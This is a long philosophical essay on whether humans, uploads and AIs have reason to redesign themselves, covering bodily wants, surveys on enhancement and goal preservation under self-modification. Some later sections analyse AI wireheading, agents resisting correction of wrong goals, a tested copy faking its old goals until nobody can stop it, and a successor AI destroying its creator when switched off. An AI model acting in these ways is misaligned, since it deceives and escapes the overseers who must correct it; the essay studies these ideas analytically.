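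Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. It also assumes the answer to the most important question by making the prize small. Someone who refused to risk her life for $50 might still risk it for a thousand more years of discovery.

Levy's other objection, as IEET explains it, is that the wager may look different to the people who actually face it. Most people would rather have £1 million for certain than a 1 percent chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might not. By Agar's own account, the people who face the wager will already have long lives and enhanced brains, so what seems like a luxury to us may be the main thing they lack. Agar responded that the vast intelligence Kurzweil envisions might take away their individuality and leave them with alien values, which would give them a reason to refuse even a safe upload.

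Michael Hauskeller pointed out that staying biological is also risky, since bodies die. A forum post also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* quotes his review of Agar's book, which calls Agar's reliance on future life extension curiously optimistic. Agar's expectation will not help a dying person who has to choose before the treatments exist.

One commenter on the post argued that the question of which object is really you has no rational answer. In this commenter's view, people who value the continuation of their thought patterns will probably be happy to upload, and people who value their biological substrate will not. Neither group is mistaken, just as it is not a mistake to prefer Coke to Pepsi. A second commenter thought it irrational to value a substrate for its own sake, but regarded rival views of the mind as more like definitions than facts, and so saw no sense in assigning them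 probabilities, as the wager does. It is fairly plausible that identity is a matter of choice, especially if Parfit was right. It is much less plausible that consciousness is, because whether anyone in the computer can feel pain does not seem to depend on what the rest of us value.

A person could avoid the wager by making an upload and keeping her brain. Agar opposes this too, but for a political reason. He doubts that people whose abilities hardly change could keep a stable agreement with machines that kept growing more powerful.

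### Which agents have to care

The founder of the famine charity can ignore the dispute if all she wants is for people to eat. An upload that felt nothing could still feed them by buying grain and hiring drivers. For her, outcome D is worth about as much as C, provided the upload works as well as she would and keeps her goal. The same is true of the astronomer if she only wants someone to find the answer. But most people also want to live, and would have to count their own death as a loss.

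Some goals require a conscious mind but don't require the original agent to survive. Suppose the astronomer thinks the early universe is so beautiful that somebody ought to see it. A conscious stranger could fulfill that goal, but an unconscious upload could not, even with perfect infrared vision.

The medical researcher at the wedding wanted to see the world 10,000 years from now, so he cannot ignore either question. His successor must be conscious, and must be him or at least be continuous with him in the way Parfit described. He would have good reason to prefer gradual replacement to a destructive scan, and to put off both while his body stayed healthy.

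An augmented human risks less at each step. Agar accepts people replacing peripheral parts of their brains, such as those that process vision, but he would stop well before the parts responsible for conscious thought.

An upload or an AI that already runs on a computer faces much less danger. If it is not conscious, it has no consciousness to lose by moving to a faster machine of the same kind. If it is conscious, Searle was wrong about computers, and the new machine should support consciousness too. The move could still raise doubts about identity, but these would matter to an AI only if it wanted to go on existing for its own sake.

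## Wants that depend on having a body

An upload could be conscious, and be the astronomer in every sense she cares about, and still miss swimming in a cold lake. Premise 5 requires that nothing she values for its own sake depends on keeping her body. Few people fully meet that condition. For most, the practical questions are how much they would lose and whether a new body could restore any of it.

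A want can depend on a body because it is a want to do or feel something physical, such as eating, dancing or being touched. It can also depend on a body because hormones, hunger or fear sustain it, even if the thing wanted is abstract. Or it can be part of a relationship that people carry on largely through their bodies, by sharing meals, a bed or a long walk.

### A runner, a parent and a mathematician

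A marathon runner's desire to finish in under three hours depends on her body in three ways. First, she wants to run the distance with legs and lungs that get tired, so a robot body that could cover it in one hour would satisfy her no more than a taxi to the finish line. A virtual race might be good enough if her simulated legs tired in the same way and the other runners faced the same limits, but not if she cares that the road is real. Second, her body supplies much of her motivation, through the pleasure of a long run and the nerves before a race. Third, her closest friends are the people she trains with in the rain.

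A father wants his four-year-old daughter to grow up safe and happy. An upload of him could pursue that goal, perhaps for longer than he could. But he also values carrying her to bed and teaching her to swim, and hormones probably contribute to his devotion even when he is away at work. His daughter, too, wants him to pick her up. A robot body with warm hands might be enough, if she accepted it. Two adults could upload together and continue their shared life in a virtual house, but he could hardly make that choice for a small child.

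A mathematician wants to prove a theorem about prime numbers. The theorem has nothing to do with her body, and she already works happily with colleagues she has never met. Only her motivation might depend on having a body. She may work late because she is curious, because she envies a rival, or because finishing a proof gives her a rush of pleasure, and her body plays some part in each.

A bodily want does not automatically defeat the case for redesign, because the agent can count its loss as a cost. Let *b* be the share of everything a person cares about that depends on her body. Suppose she now achieves 90 percent of her bodily goals and 50 percent of the rest, and that redesign would raise the rest to 80 percent but leave her with none of the bodily ones. Ignoring the risks of the operation, redesign is better when

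80 × (1 − *b*) > 50 × (1 − *b*) + 90 × *b*

which is true when *b* is less than 0.25. The mathematician may well fall below that figure and the runner almost certainly does not. The formula assumes that a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for any bodily loss. A father who would not give up holding his daughter for anything rejects that assumption, and for him premise 5 simply fails.

### Phantom motivation

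The mathematician's case worried Szabo in 1993. He thought an upload whose drives came from organs it had left behind might have no motivation at all. He called this "phantom motivation", by analogy with the pain people feel in a phantom limb, an arm or leg they no longer have. "Why expand memory or CPU?" he asked, and why not hide in an archive until the universe ends? He thought an upload would have to hunger for more memory or CPU, because wanting it in the abstract was not enough.

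His question raises a more basic problem than the runner's loss. If the astronomer came out of the operation with no urge to look for the first galaxies, she would have no use for extra memory. Premise 1, which was true of her when she agreed to the operation, would no longer be true when she woke up.

Goals in general do not require hormones, since a chess program pursues checkmate without them. But human motivation evolved in a body full of chemical signals, and a brain copied without those signals might not work in the same way. Szabo thought it was not at all clear whether an upload of the neurons alone would keep 90 percent of a person's identity or 10 percent.

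Doctors often treat prostate cancer with drugs that suppress testosterone. Many patients lose most of their interest in sex, and some become tired or depressed, but they generally still want to see their grandchildren and finish their projects. So suppressing one hormone can weaken one group of wants and leave most others intact. This is only a partial test of how wants depend on the body, because these patients keep all their other hormones, and no one has observed a human mind that lost every bodily signal at once.

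### Simulating the body or redirecting its drives

One remedy is to simulate the body along with the brain, including artificial glands, a stomach that empties, and meals that have a taste. This would protect the mathematician's motivation and return some of what the runner enjoys, but it would also bring back some of the limits that made redesign attractive. A person who sleeps for eight hours and spends two on meals has 14 hours left in the day. An upload that needed neither sleep nor meals would have all 24, but one that faithfully simulated both would still have only 14.

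In the earlier example, suppose that a simulated body let the person achieve 60 percent of her bodily goals instead of none, but used time and computing power that reduced her success with her other goals from 80 percent to 70. Redesign would then be better whenever *b* was below 0.4. The simulated body makes redesign attractive to more people, but each of them gains less from it. It also changes the argument's conclusion, because she would be leaving biology while simulating much of her old body, and she would have a reason to keep the parts she enjoyed.

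Some bodily wants may be useful to an agent that expects to live for a very long time. The philosopher Richard Momeyer answered Williams's worry about boredom by pointing out that desires for food and sex renew themselves, so nobody satisfies them permanently. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, finds this reply impressive. An upload that deleted its appetites to save time might lose some of its best protection against boredom.

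Szabo's preferred remedy was to attach old drives to new objects. An upload's hunger could respond to a shortage of memory or electric power instead of fat and protein, and its sense of beauty to good code or a good business deal. In the most ambitious version, which he called "fetish engineering," sexual desire would attach to learning or earning money. He wanted people to begin retraining themselves long before they uploaded, and proposed measuring their progress by how many hours a day they still spent on purely biological ends. He also expected competition to force uploads in this direction.

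Human drives already attach to new objects, which makes the idea of redirecting them less strange. As Szabo pointed out, people use birth control and give parental care to pets. But redirecting a drive would undermine the instrumental argument in a way that simulating the body would not. If someone gave an upload a hunger for memory, it would want memory for its own sake, and that desire would no longer show that memory is useful for almost any goal.

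Redirecting a want also does not satisfy it. If technicians replaced the runner's love of running with a love of organizing databases, she would have no complaint afterwards, but she would not have got what she wants today, so by her present standards the change is a loss. Losing a want would be a gain for a smoker who hates his craving for cigarettes, and Szabo noted that many people already find their appetite for food excessive. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for the bodily wants that a person is glad to have.

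### Goals the brain knows nothing about

A more radical view is that some of a person's values lie outside the brain. The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits and destroys cancerous cells without the person knowing. The gut has hundreds of millions of neurons and can run digestion largely without help from the brain. A thermostat has a goal of sorts without feeling anything. On this view an organ can have one too, so someone who uploaded only her brain would abandon the goals of her other organs.

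Supporters can point to cases in which most people would put the body's needs ahead of what the person says she wants. If a teenager with anorexia sincerely says she does not want to eat, but her pulse and blood pressure are falling dangerously low, her doctors will still try to feed her.

One reply is that a thermostat does not understand or care about temperature, so its setting is a goal only in a figurative sense. Another is that the body matters because of what it contributes to a person's experience. Both replies are consistent with feeding a patient who has anorexia. Her doctors can justify it without assuming that her liver has a point of view, because she will probably be glad to be alive when she recovers.

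The replies seem right about premise 5, which concerns what the *agent* wants for its own sake. Most of the body's regulation serves to keep the body running, so an upload would no longer need it, just as a house without a furnace doesn't need the furnace's thermostat. The computer that replaced the body would need its own protection against heat, power cuts and intruders, but the upload would want this protection for ordinary instrumental reasons. The radical view is more convincing about signals from the gut and the immune system that affect appetite and mood. These signals add to Szabo's worry, because an upload might need many more organs than the obvious glands to go on wanting what the person wanted.

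### Caring about other people

Agar fears that radical enhancement might stop people caring about those they love. He argues that many of our desires may depend on our having roughly our current mental powers, so a simulated body would not ease this fear. He expects most parents to find the prospect of not caring about their children as chilling as that of being unable to protect them.

If the father wants only that his daughter should thrive, a faithful guardian could see to it after he lost interest. But most parents also want to keep loving their child, and no guardian can do that for them. Agar's fear is different from the risk that a faulty scan would accidentally change a person's goals, because on his account the love would fade even if the operation went perfectly.

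Agar offers this as a suspicion, and there is little evidence for it. Very intelligent people do not seem to love their children any less than others. But humans differ very little from one another compared with how much a human differs from a mind that thinks a million times faster, so we can infer little about such a mind from family life today.

Blackford is more relaxed about people's values changing in general. Children usually want to grow up, even though they can sense that adults care about different things. People train as doctors and have babies knowing that the experience will change what matters to them. He thinks human values include some openness to change and need not include a wish to remain human. But he makes an exception for social bonds, which he assumes everyone wants to keep. He says enhancement should not weaken the empathy these bonds rest on, so he is closer to Agar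 on the father's case than he first appears.

### Wanting a sense one has never had

Other redesigns would add something new, and it is not obvious that anyone can rationally want an experience she cannot imagine. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem well known in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. As Blackford explains, Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes the standards by which she judges it.

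Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say that it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's tastes. You cannot work out how good their life would be for you, because you do not know what it is like. It is also unclear whether you should decide by your present preferences or by the ones you would have afterwards.

Paul's problem is that the agent cannot assign a value to *U*(redesign). But the astronomer can assign one if she wants infrared vision only as a means. She needs to know how often it would lead her to the right object in the sky, and she can find that out by testing someone who already has it. What infrared looks like makes no difference to her calculation, so Good's theorem applies even to a sense she cannot imagine. Similarly, a blind person who doesn't know what sight is like can have good reason to want a camera that detects obstacles.

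The problem is serious for someone who wants the experience itself. The robot Cavil seems to want both to collect data about gamma rays and to know what it is like to see them. If so, he cannot judge in advance how much he would enjoy seeing them. Paul suggests that people in this position can choose an experience in order to discover what it is like and who they will become. That seems a good reason, but it is a final reason, not an instrumental one. Cavil would want gamma-ray vision out of curiosity, and an agent without that curiosity would not have this reason.

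Blackford adds the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to become a doctor, and she can watch doctors to see roughly what her new values will be. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure, with no particular result in mind. The first people to choose a radical enhancement would be on an adventure, because they would have no role models. Blackford concludes that radical enhancement should proceed through moderate steps.

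An augmented human can often follow this advice. Someone curious about a sense of north can wear the feelSpace belt for a month, talk to other wearers, and take it off if she dislikes it. Someone considering destructive uploading could not return to her old brain afterward, so she would have to rely on the reports of earlier uploads, and she might reasonably wonder whether they would have said the same before they changed.

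### What people say they would choose

Surveys give some idea of how many people would accept a redesign, though the redesigns they cover vary widely. The mildest is a longer life in the same body. In a telephone survey for *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked a nationally representative sample of 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no, although 68 percent thought most other people would say yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 more than American life expectancy at the time, and only 9 percent wanted to live past 100.

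These answers are weak evidence about attachment to the body, because the treatment would have let people keep it. Pew deliberately did not specify how healthy a typical 120-year-old would be, so some people may have pictured decades in a nursing home. Two-thirds also expected longer lives to strain natural resources, and a similar share thought only the wealthy would get the treatment. Someone who refuses for those reasons is objecting to the treatment's drawbacks, which belong under premise 7.

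In 2021, Pew asked Americans whether they would want a computer chip in the brain that would let them process information more quickly and accurately (Pew Research Center, *Computer chips in human brains*, 2024). Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 78 percent would not and 20 percent would. In a 2016 survey of more than 4,000 people, which worded the question slightly differently, 66 percent refused the chip and 32 percent accepted it, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

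In the later survey, 63 percent agreed that widespread use of the chips would be "meddling with nature" and would cross a line. But 77 percent favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people move, and 64 percent supported them as a treatment for mental decline in old age. Most people therefore object to using the chips on healthy people rather than to brain chips as such, although the first answer on its own sounds like final value placed on the natural body, or at least a moral rule about it.

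They also doubted that it would work. Only 24 percent thought widespread use of the chips would improve people's decisions, while 31 percent expected worse ones. About half thought unwanted changes to the brain would happen often. People with these doubts reject premise 3 or premise 7, and may not be particularly attached to an unaltered brain.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents told Pew that an off switch would make widespread use of the chip implants more acceptable. Vanian (2022), a news report that gives the sample as 10,260 adults, overstated this finding by writing that six in ten Americans would consider an implant if they could turn it on and off. People can find widespread use more acceptable without wanting an implant themselves.

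Research on uploading has mostly measured moral approval. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 952 participants. They read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements about whether he had acted immorally or should be punished.

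In one of these studies, 160 visitors to a Finnish library each read one of four versions of a story, in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between versions, but with about 40 readers for each, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Across the project, whether the scientist's original body died also made no difference. If people condemned uploading because they valued the human body for its own sake, they should have condemned it more when the body died.

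Other attitudes predicted the answers better. People who cared about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn the scientist, while science fiction fans and people anxious about death were more likely to approve. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggests that sexual disgust might matter because nobody could have children in the ordinary way with an upload. That would fit the idea that some wants depend on shared bodily life, but it is a guess made after the results were known.

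Approval also varied with belief in an afterlife in a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), which gave a similar story to 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among those who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. All three averages are close to the midpoint, so the typical reader was neither horrified nor enthusiastic. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered approved slightly less.

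Support for developing the technology is also lukewarm. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*. Average support for developing mind uploading was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.28 for making other planets habitable. Men, younger people and those who followed science news were more supportive.

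Two surveys found more interest in options that do not require giving up the body for good. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) asked 1,001 Dubai residents about various ways of using avatar bodies to extend their abilities. More than 40 percent approved of most of the uses. The respondents were already receptive to the idea, since 85 percent had a positive view of robots. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) found that 20.1 percent of 249 Swiss adults were interested in having their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival, or intended to sign up. The sample was small, and some of the researchers work for a company that sells the service.

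None of these surveys asked people directly whether they would give up their bodies for a longer life or a better mind. The answers show that many people would turn down a redesign, but valuing the body for its own sake is only one of their reasons.

### Attachment or status quo bias

People may also refuse simply because they prefer what they already have. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* to check for this *status quo bias*. The test applies to anything that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan. If someone thinks that increasing it would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is about as good as any, and she should explain why. If she can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of her view.

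Suppose the astronomer refuses an implant that would double her working memory, though she would certainly also refuse an operation to halve it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the number of things she can now hold in mind, four or five, were ideal for studying galaxies. She might still have a good reason to refuse the implant, such as that the operation could be dangerous or that a larger memory might slow down some other kind of thinking. But if she can give no such reason, her refusal is weak evidence that she values her present brain for its own sake.

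The Pew answers on lifespan do not fit a simple status quo bias. Most people would presumably also refuse to have their lives cut to 60 years, but the median person wanted to live to 90, somewhat longer than the average American could expect. Fear of a frail old age could explain why people did not want to live much longer than that.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* challenges a refusal more strongly. Suppose an illness is slowly damaging the astronomer's memory, and doctors give her an implant that makes up for the loss. Years later the illness clears up by itself. Her memory is now better than it ever was, and she can keep it or have the implant removed. If she would keep it, her original objection to such a memory was probably a fear of change. The case is close to what Americans already accept, since most of those Pew surveyed supported chips for mental decline but did not want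 one as an improvement.

The test works less well for leaving the body altogether. There is no scale from more human body to less, so it is hard to say what the reverse of uploading would be. Asking an upload whether it would like to go back does not settle the matter, since it might say no either because its fears had been groundless or because it had lost the wants that its body used to satisfy. Paul found it hard to choose between the preferences a person has before such a change and the ones they have after it.

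The test also cannot show that one kind of attachment is a mistake. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a more valuable one, even though she does not think hers is the best possible ring. Someone could feel the same way about her own hands, or about the body in which she gave birth to her children. If she does, keeping that body is one of her final goals, and premise 5 is false for her, however much better another body would be.

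### Agents without bodily wants

Premise 5 is trivially true of an AI whose makers gave it a human-like body but no bodily final goals. It may still have something like hunger, such as a signal that makes it look for a socket when its battery runs low. But it wants the electricity only so that it can keep working, and if it moved to a machine with a permanent power supply, it could drop the signal and lose nothing it cared about. It might also want to keep its hands because its patient finds them comforting, but it would give them up as soon as something else comforted the patient better.

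By contrast, a faithful upload of a person would inherit her appetites along with her memories, including a desire for food even though it had no stomach. Developers could also deliberately give an AI bodily wants, and premise 5 would then be as doubtful for that AI as it is for the runner. The premise depends on what an agent wants, and being digital or biological does not guarantee any particular wants.

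## Whether the agent's goals would survive the change

The redesign itself can also change what an agent wants. An upload might remember being the astronomer and still enjoy a virtual swim, yet no longer care how the first galaxies formed. Premise 6 requires the resulting agent to still have the final goals for which the original agent chose the change.

### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky explains why this matters with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi judges the pill by the goals he has when he is deciding whether to take it. He does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it, so he refuses, even though taking it might leave him perfectly content, since he would then be doing what he wanted.

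The same reasoning applies to goals that have nothing to do with morality. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that makes paperclips and is considering whether to make thumbtacks instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result, so it would judge switching to thumbtacks a bad idea.

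This reasoning applies only to final goals. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns more. If the astronomer discovers that she could learn more from radio waves than from infrared light, she should stop wanting infrared eyes.

An agent therefore has a reason to avoid any redesign that might alter its final goals, and the strength of that reason depends on what the redesign changes. A new camera does not alter the astronomer's brain. More storage, or a faster processor running the same program, probably would not change what an upload wants. Changing how a mind learns and decides is riskier, because nobody knows how to do that without affecting its motives. Such changes may also increase its intelligence the most.

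### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a redesign would make an agent ten times as effective and has a 90 percent chance of preserving its goals. Let 1 stand for what the agent would achieve by staying as it is, and measure every result by its old goals. If a successor with changed goals would merely be useless, the expected result of the redesign is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

and the agent should go ahead. If a changed successor would do 100 units of harm, the expected result is

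0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

and the agent should refuse, even though the redesign would go well nine times out of ten. The two options are equally good when the harm is 80, since 9 − 0.1 × 80 = 1.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the goals survive, *k* the gain in effectiveness and *H* the harm a changed successor would do. The redesign is worthwhile when

*p* × *k* − (1 − *p*) × *H* > 1

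The table applies this to a tenfold gain.

| Harm done by a changed successor | Expected result if *p* is 90% | Lowest *p* at which redesign breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 55% |
| 80 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 92% |
| 1,000 | −91 | 99.1% |

A successor that worked against the old goals as effectively as the agent had hoped to work for them would do 10 units of harm, and the redesign would still be a good bet. To do 80 units, it would have to destroy far more than the agent could ever have built. That is possible when other people are working towards the same goal. If the founder of the famine charity became an upload that cared only about acquiring computers, it might take electricity and money from every other charity too. The astronomer has less to fear from an upload that lost interest in galaxies, since other astronomers could keep studying them.

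A backup would not necessarily help. The changed successor would have the same reason to protect its new goals as the original had to protect the old ones, so it would not want to restore the backup. Another agent would have to restore it, such as an unmodified copy that still controlled the power supply.

The risk also accumulates with each redesign. An agent that redesigned itself ten times, with a 90 percent chance of keeping its goals each time, would have only about a 35 percent chance of finishing with the goals it started with. To have a 90 percent chance overall, it would need about a 99 percent chance at each step.

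### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

This calculation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what happens when an agent does not. In their model, each action does something in the world and also sets either the policy (the rule for selecting actions) or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ < 1 gives later steps less weight.

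They compare three agents, which differ in how they work out the value of a plan:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if changing itself would make no difference to them.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts that its future self will act on whatever policy or goals it has by then.

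In one example, an AI plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility depends on winning. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent makes the change, because no plan could score higher than 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the discounted scores add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, the highest total possible. Its chess moves then no longer affect its utility, and it might care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back.

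The ignorant agent expects to play the same chess either way, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would not try to win if losing gave it maximum utility. Since it wants to win, it leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing the best actions will keep choosing actions that are best by its original utility function, however it modifies itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion about an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite improvement. The later proof also covers an agent that sometimes makes changes it expects to be neutral. To be safe, an agent has to foresee how a change would affect its behaviour as well as judge the change by its present goals, since the ignorant agent also judges by its present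 goals.

The proof allows redesign, since a realistic agent could adopt a faster program that made the same decisions. But it describes an agent that already makes ideal choices and knows what each modification would do. The astronomer wants a better mind because her choices are not ideal, and she cannot be sure what the new mind would do.

Protecting goals this well has disadvantages, even for an agent that can foresee the effects. If designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it would resist correction. If they meant its goals to improve as it learned, it might modify itself to stop learning. Humans have a similar difficulty because, as Bostrom observes, we often do not know precisely what our final goals are. A young upload that fixed its goals permanently might preserve a mistake about what it really wanted.

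### Trusting a smarter successor

The astronomer could not predict every decision of a much more intelligent successor, because that would require her to be about as intelligent as it is. She would have to trust it on more general grounds, of which mathematical proof would be the most reliable. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful according to its current utility function.

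In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a difficulty with this approach. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove, using a fixed set of logical rules, that the action is safe, and suppose it could build a faster successor that uses the same rules in the same way. It can examine the successor's code and prove that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. But it must also prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Because both use the same rules, the program would have to prove that its own rules can be trusted.

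The mathematician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules this out. A consistent set of rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these rules prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The program would have to check each of its successor's decisions for itself, which would defeat the purpose of building something smarter. It could instead build a successor that used weaker rules, since stronger rules can sometimes prove that weaker ones are reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

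An agent that accepts high probability instead of proof avoids this form of the difficulty, just as people trust surgeons without proof. An upload that tested changes on copies of itself, as Sotala describes, could also check whether the copies still had its original goals. But its tests would cover only the situations it had thought of. A copy with new goals might also realise that it was being tested and pretend to have the old ones until nobody could stop it.

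### Goals that no longer fit the world

A goal may also become unclear without anyone altering it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not include those things, and the goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

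Suppose the founder of the famine charity wants nobody to go hungry. After uploading, she runs copies of herself, each with a simulated appetite. If she pauses a copy while it is hungry, it is unclear whether someone is going hungry. Before she uploaded, she never had to distinguish between a hungry person and a stored description of one. The astronomer could have a similar problem if she wanted to identify the first galaxy. With better senses and a better theory, she might find a continuous range of objects, from small clusters of stars to full galaxies, with no fact about which one was the first galaxy.

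De Blanc suggests translating the goal by matching each state in the new model with the states in the old one that behave most like it. Legislators do something similar when they decide how a law about letters should apply to email. But several translations may fit equally well, and the old goal may give no basis for choosing between them.

This slightly weakens the case for new senses, because Good's theorem assumes that the agent can still judge how valuable each outcome is after it learns something new. Infrared eyes would probably not confuse the astronomer about what she wants, since she already understands infrared light, but a sense that completely changed how she divided the world into objects might.

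### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib argues that most AIs would decide not to improve themselves because of dangers like these. Many people fear AI more capable than themselves because its goals may differ from theirs and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself. An AI considering building a more capable AI has the same reasons to fear it.

In one of his examples, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. When the creator tries to switch it off, the new system destroys its creator.

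An AI could still come into conflict with a successor that has an exact copy of its goal. If the first AI values only paperclips that *it* makes, the successor will value only those that the successor makes. The two would compete for the same steel, and the more capable one would probably win. The first AI could try to avoid this by making both systems serve one shared goal, or by changing its own code instead of building a separate system. Salib thinks it would still face much the same problems humans face when they try to control what a powerful AI wants.

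According to Salib, an AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that an improved version shared its goals. An AI with only the first might improve itself recklessly, while one with all three could do so safely. Salib expects many AIs to have the first two but lack the third, because people can already recognise the danger but do not know how to remove it. He therefore predicts that, if AIs had their way, progress would stall for a while at roughly human level. He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than humans can.

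So far, people decide whether to build better AI. Developers already use earlier models to help build new ones, but those models help because people instruct them to. Their help is not evidence that they want better successors, so it does not refute Salib's prediction.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves will do so because being smarter helps with almost any goal. But this argument considers only the benefit of the change and not its risk. An agent could agree that a tenfold improvement would be very useful and still refuse it if it carried a 10 percent chance of producing a disastrous successor.

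A better reply to Salib is that many improvements do not create a new mind. An AI could run on faster chips, gather better information, use narrow tools, or make temporary copies and delete them after each task. An upload could add a calculator to its mind before changing anything connected with its motives, then use its greater ability to check the next step. Salib's defenders can answer that these cautious changes would bring smaller gains and that their risks would still add up.

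Another objection is that some goals may be easier to pass on than others. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might easily check that its successor shares that goal, while an upload would have to preserve an entire human character. Salib's argument would then apply more strongly to the upload than to the paperclip maker. However, the main difficulty may be getting a learning mind to keep any goal at all, and then having a simple goal would not help much.

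Salib's argument is also much stronger against redesigning a mind than against redesigning a body. Cavil could probably replace his eyes with a gamma-ray detector without much risk to his goals, because the part of him that decides what he wants would stay the same. An AI worried about premise 6 might therefore be happy to leave its human-like body but refuse to become more intelligent.

### Changing goals on purpose

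In some situations, an agent has good reason to change its final goals. Bostrom lists four:

- **Signalling:** other agents may cooperate only if they can see that it has certain goals.
- **Other people's preferences:** someone may care what goals it has, and it may want to please or frustrate that person.
- **Preferences about its own goals:** it may want to become, for example, an agent that values compassion.
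- **Storage:** part of its utility function may take up a lot of space and be very unlikely to matter.

Miller and colleagues work through the first of these. An AI wants Alice's help and promises to reward her afterwards. Her help is worth 10 to the AI, and rewarding her would reduce that gain by 3. Both could gain from the deal. But once Alice has helped, the AI has nothing more to gain by rewarding her. She foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. If it could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking promises, she would believe it and help, and it would end up with 7.

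A similar change can make a threat believable. Omohundro suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, to deter others from attacking. In both cases, the agent has to care how others treat it, and those others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. They could see this more easily in an upload whose code they could inspect than in a person. The agent might also have to show that it could not change its goals back.

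The AI that makes a promise to Alice follows the same reasoning as Gandhi. It judges the change by the goals it had before the change, and finds that the change would help achieve them. An agent has reason to avoid a change only if the change is bad by its present standards, so premise 6 need not require every goal to stay the same.

Bostrom gives a more familiar case, in which someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. She may want to become someone who loves that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent and accept that it will change her. An Extropian who hoped redesign would reshape his emotions could likewise welcome some new goals, but he would still have reason to worry about changes he had not chosen.

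### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on means-rationality, but they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality.

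In an example from Southan and colleagues, which a critic retells in simplified form, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day without pressing the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it, so according to Southan and colleagues, she was never irrational.

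Southan and colleagues argue that she was not irrational on the first day, even though she still wanted a blue wall and knew what would happen if she left the button alone. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of something it will need later, such as the paint. But they make an exception when the agent loses the goal itself, because it will never fail to achieve a goal that it still has at the time.

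In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means to a goal, and that keeping the goal is one of them. This seems right. Marian wants the wall to be blue, not merely to avoid having an unachieved goal, and the wall would stay unpainted whether she gave away her paint or let her goal disappear. Likewise, the astronomer wants to know how the first galaxies formed, and she would not find out from an upload that had lost interest in the question.

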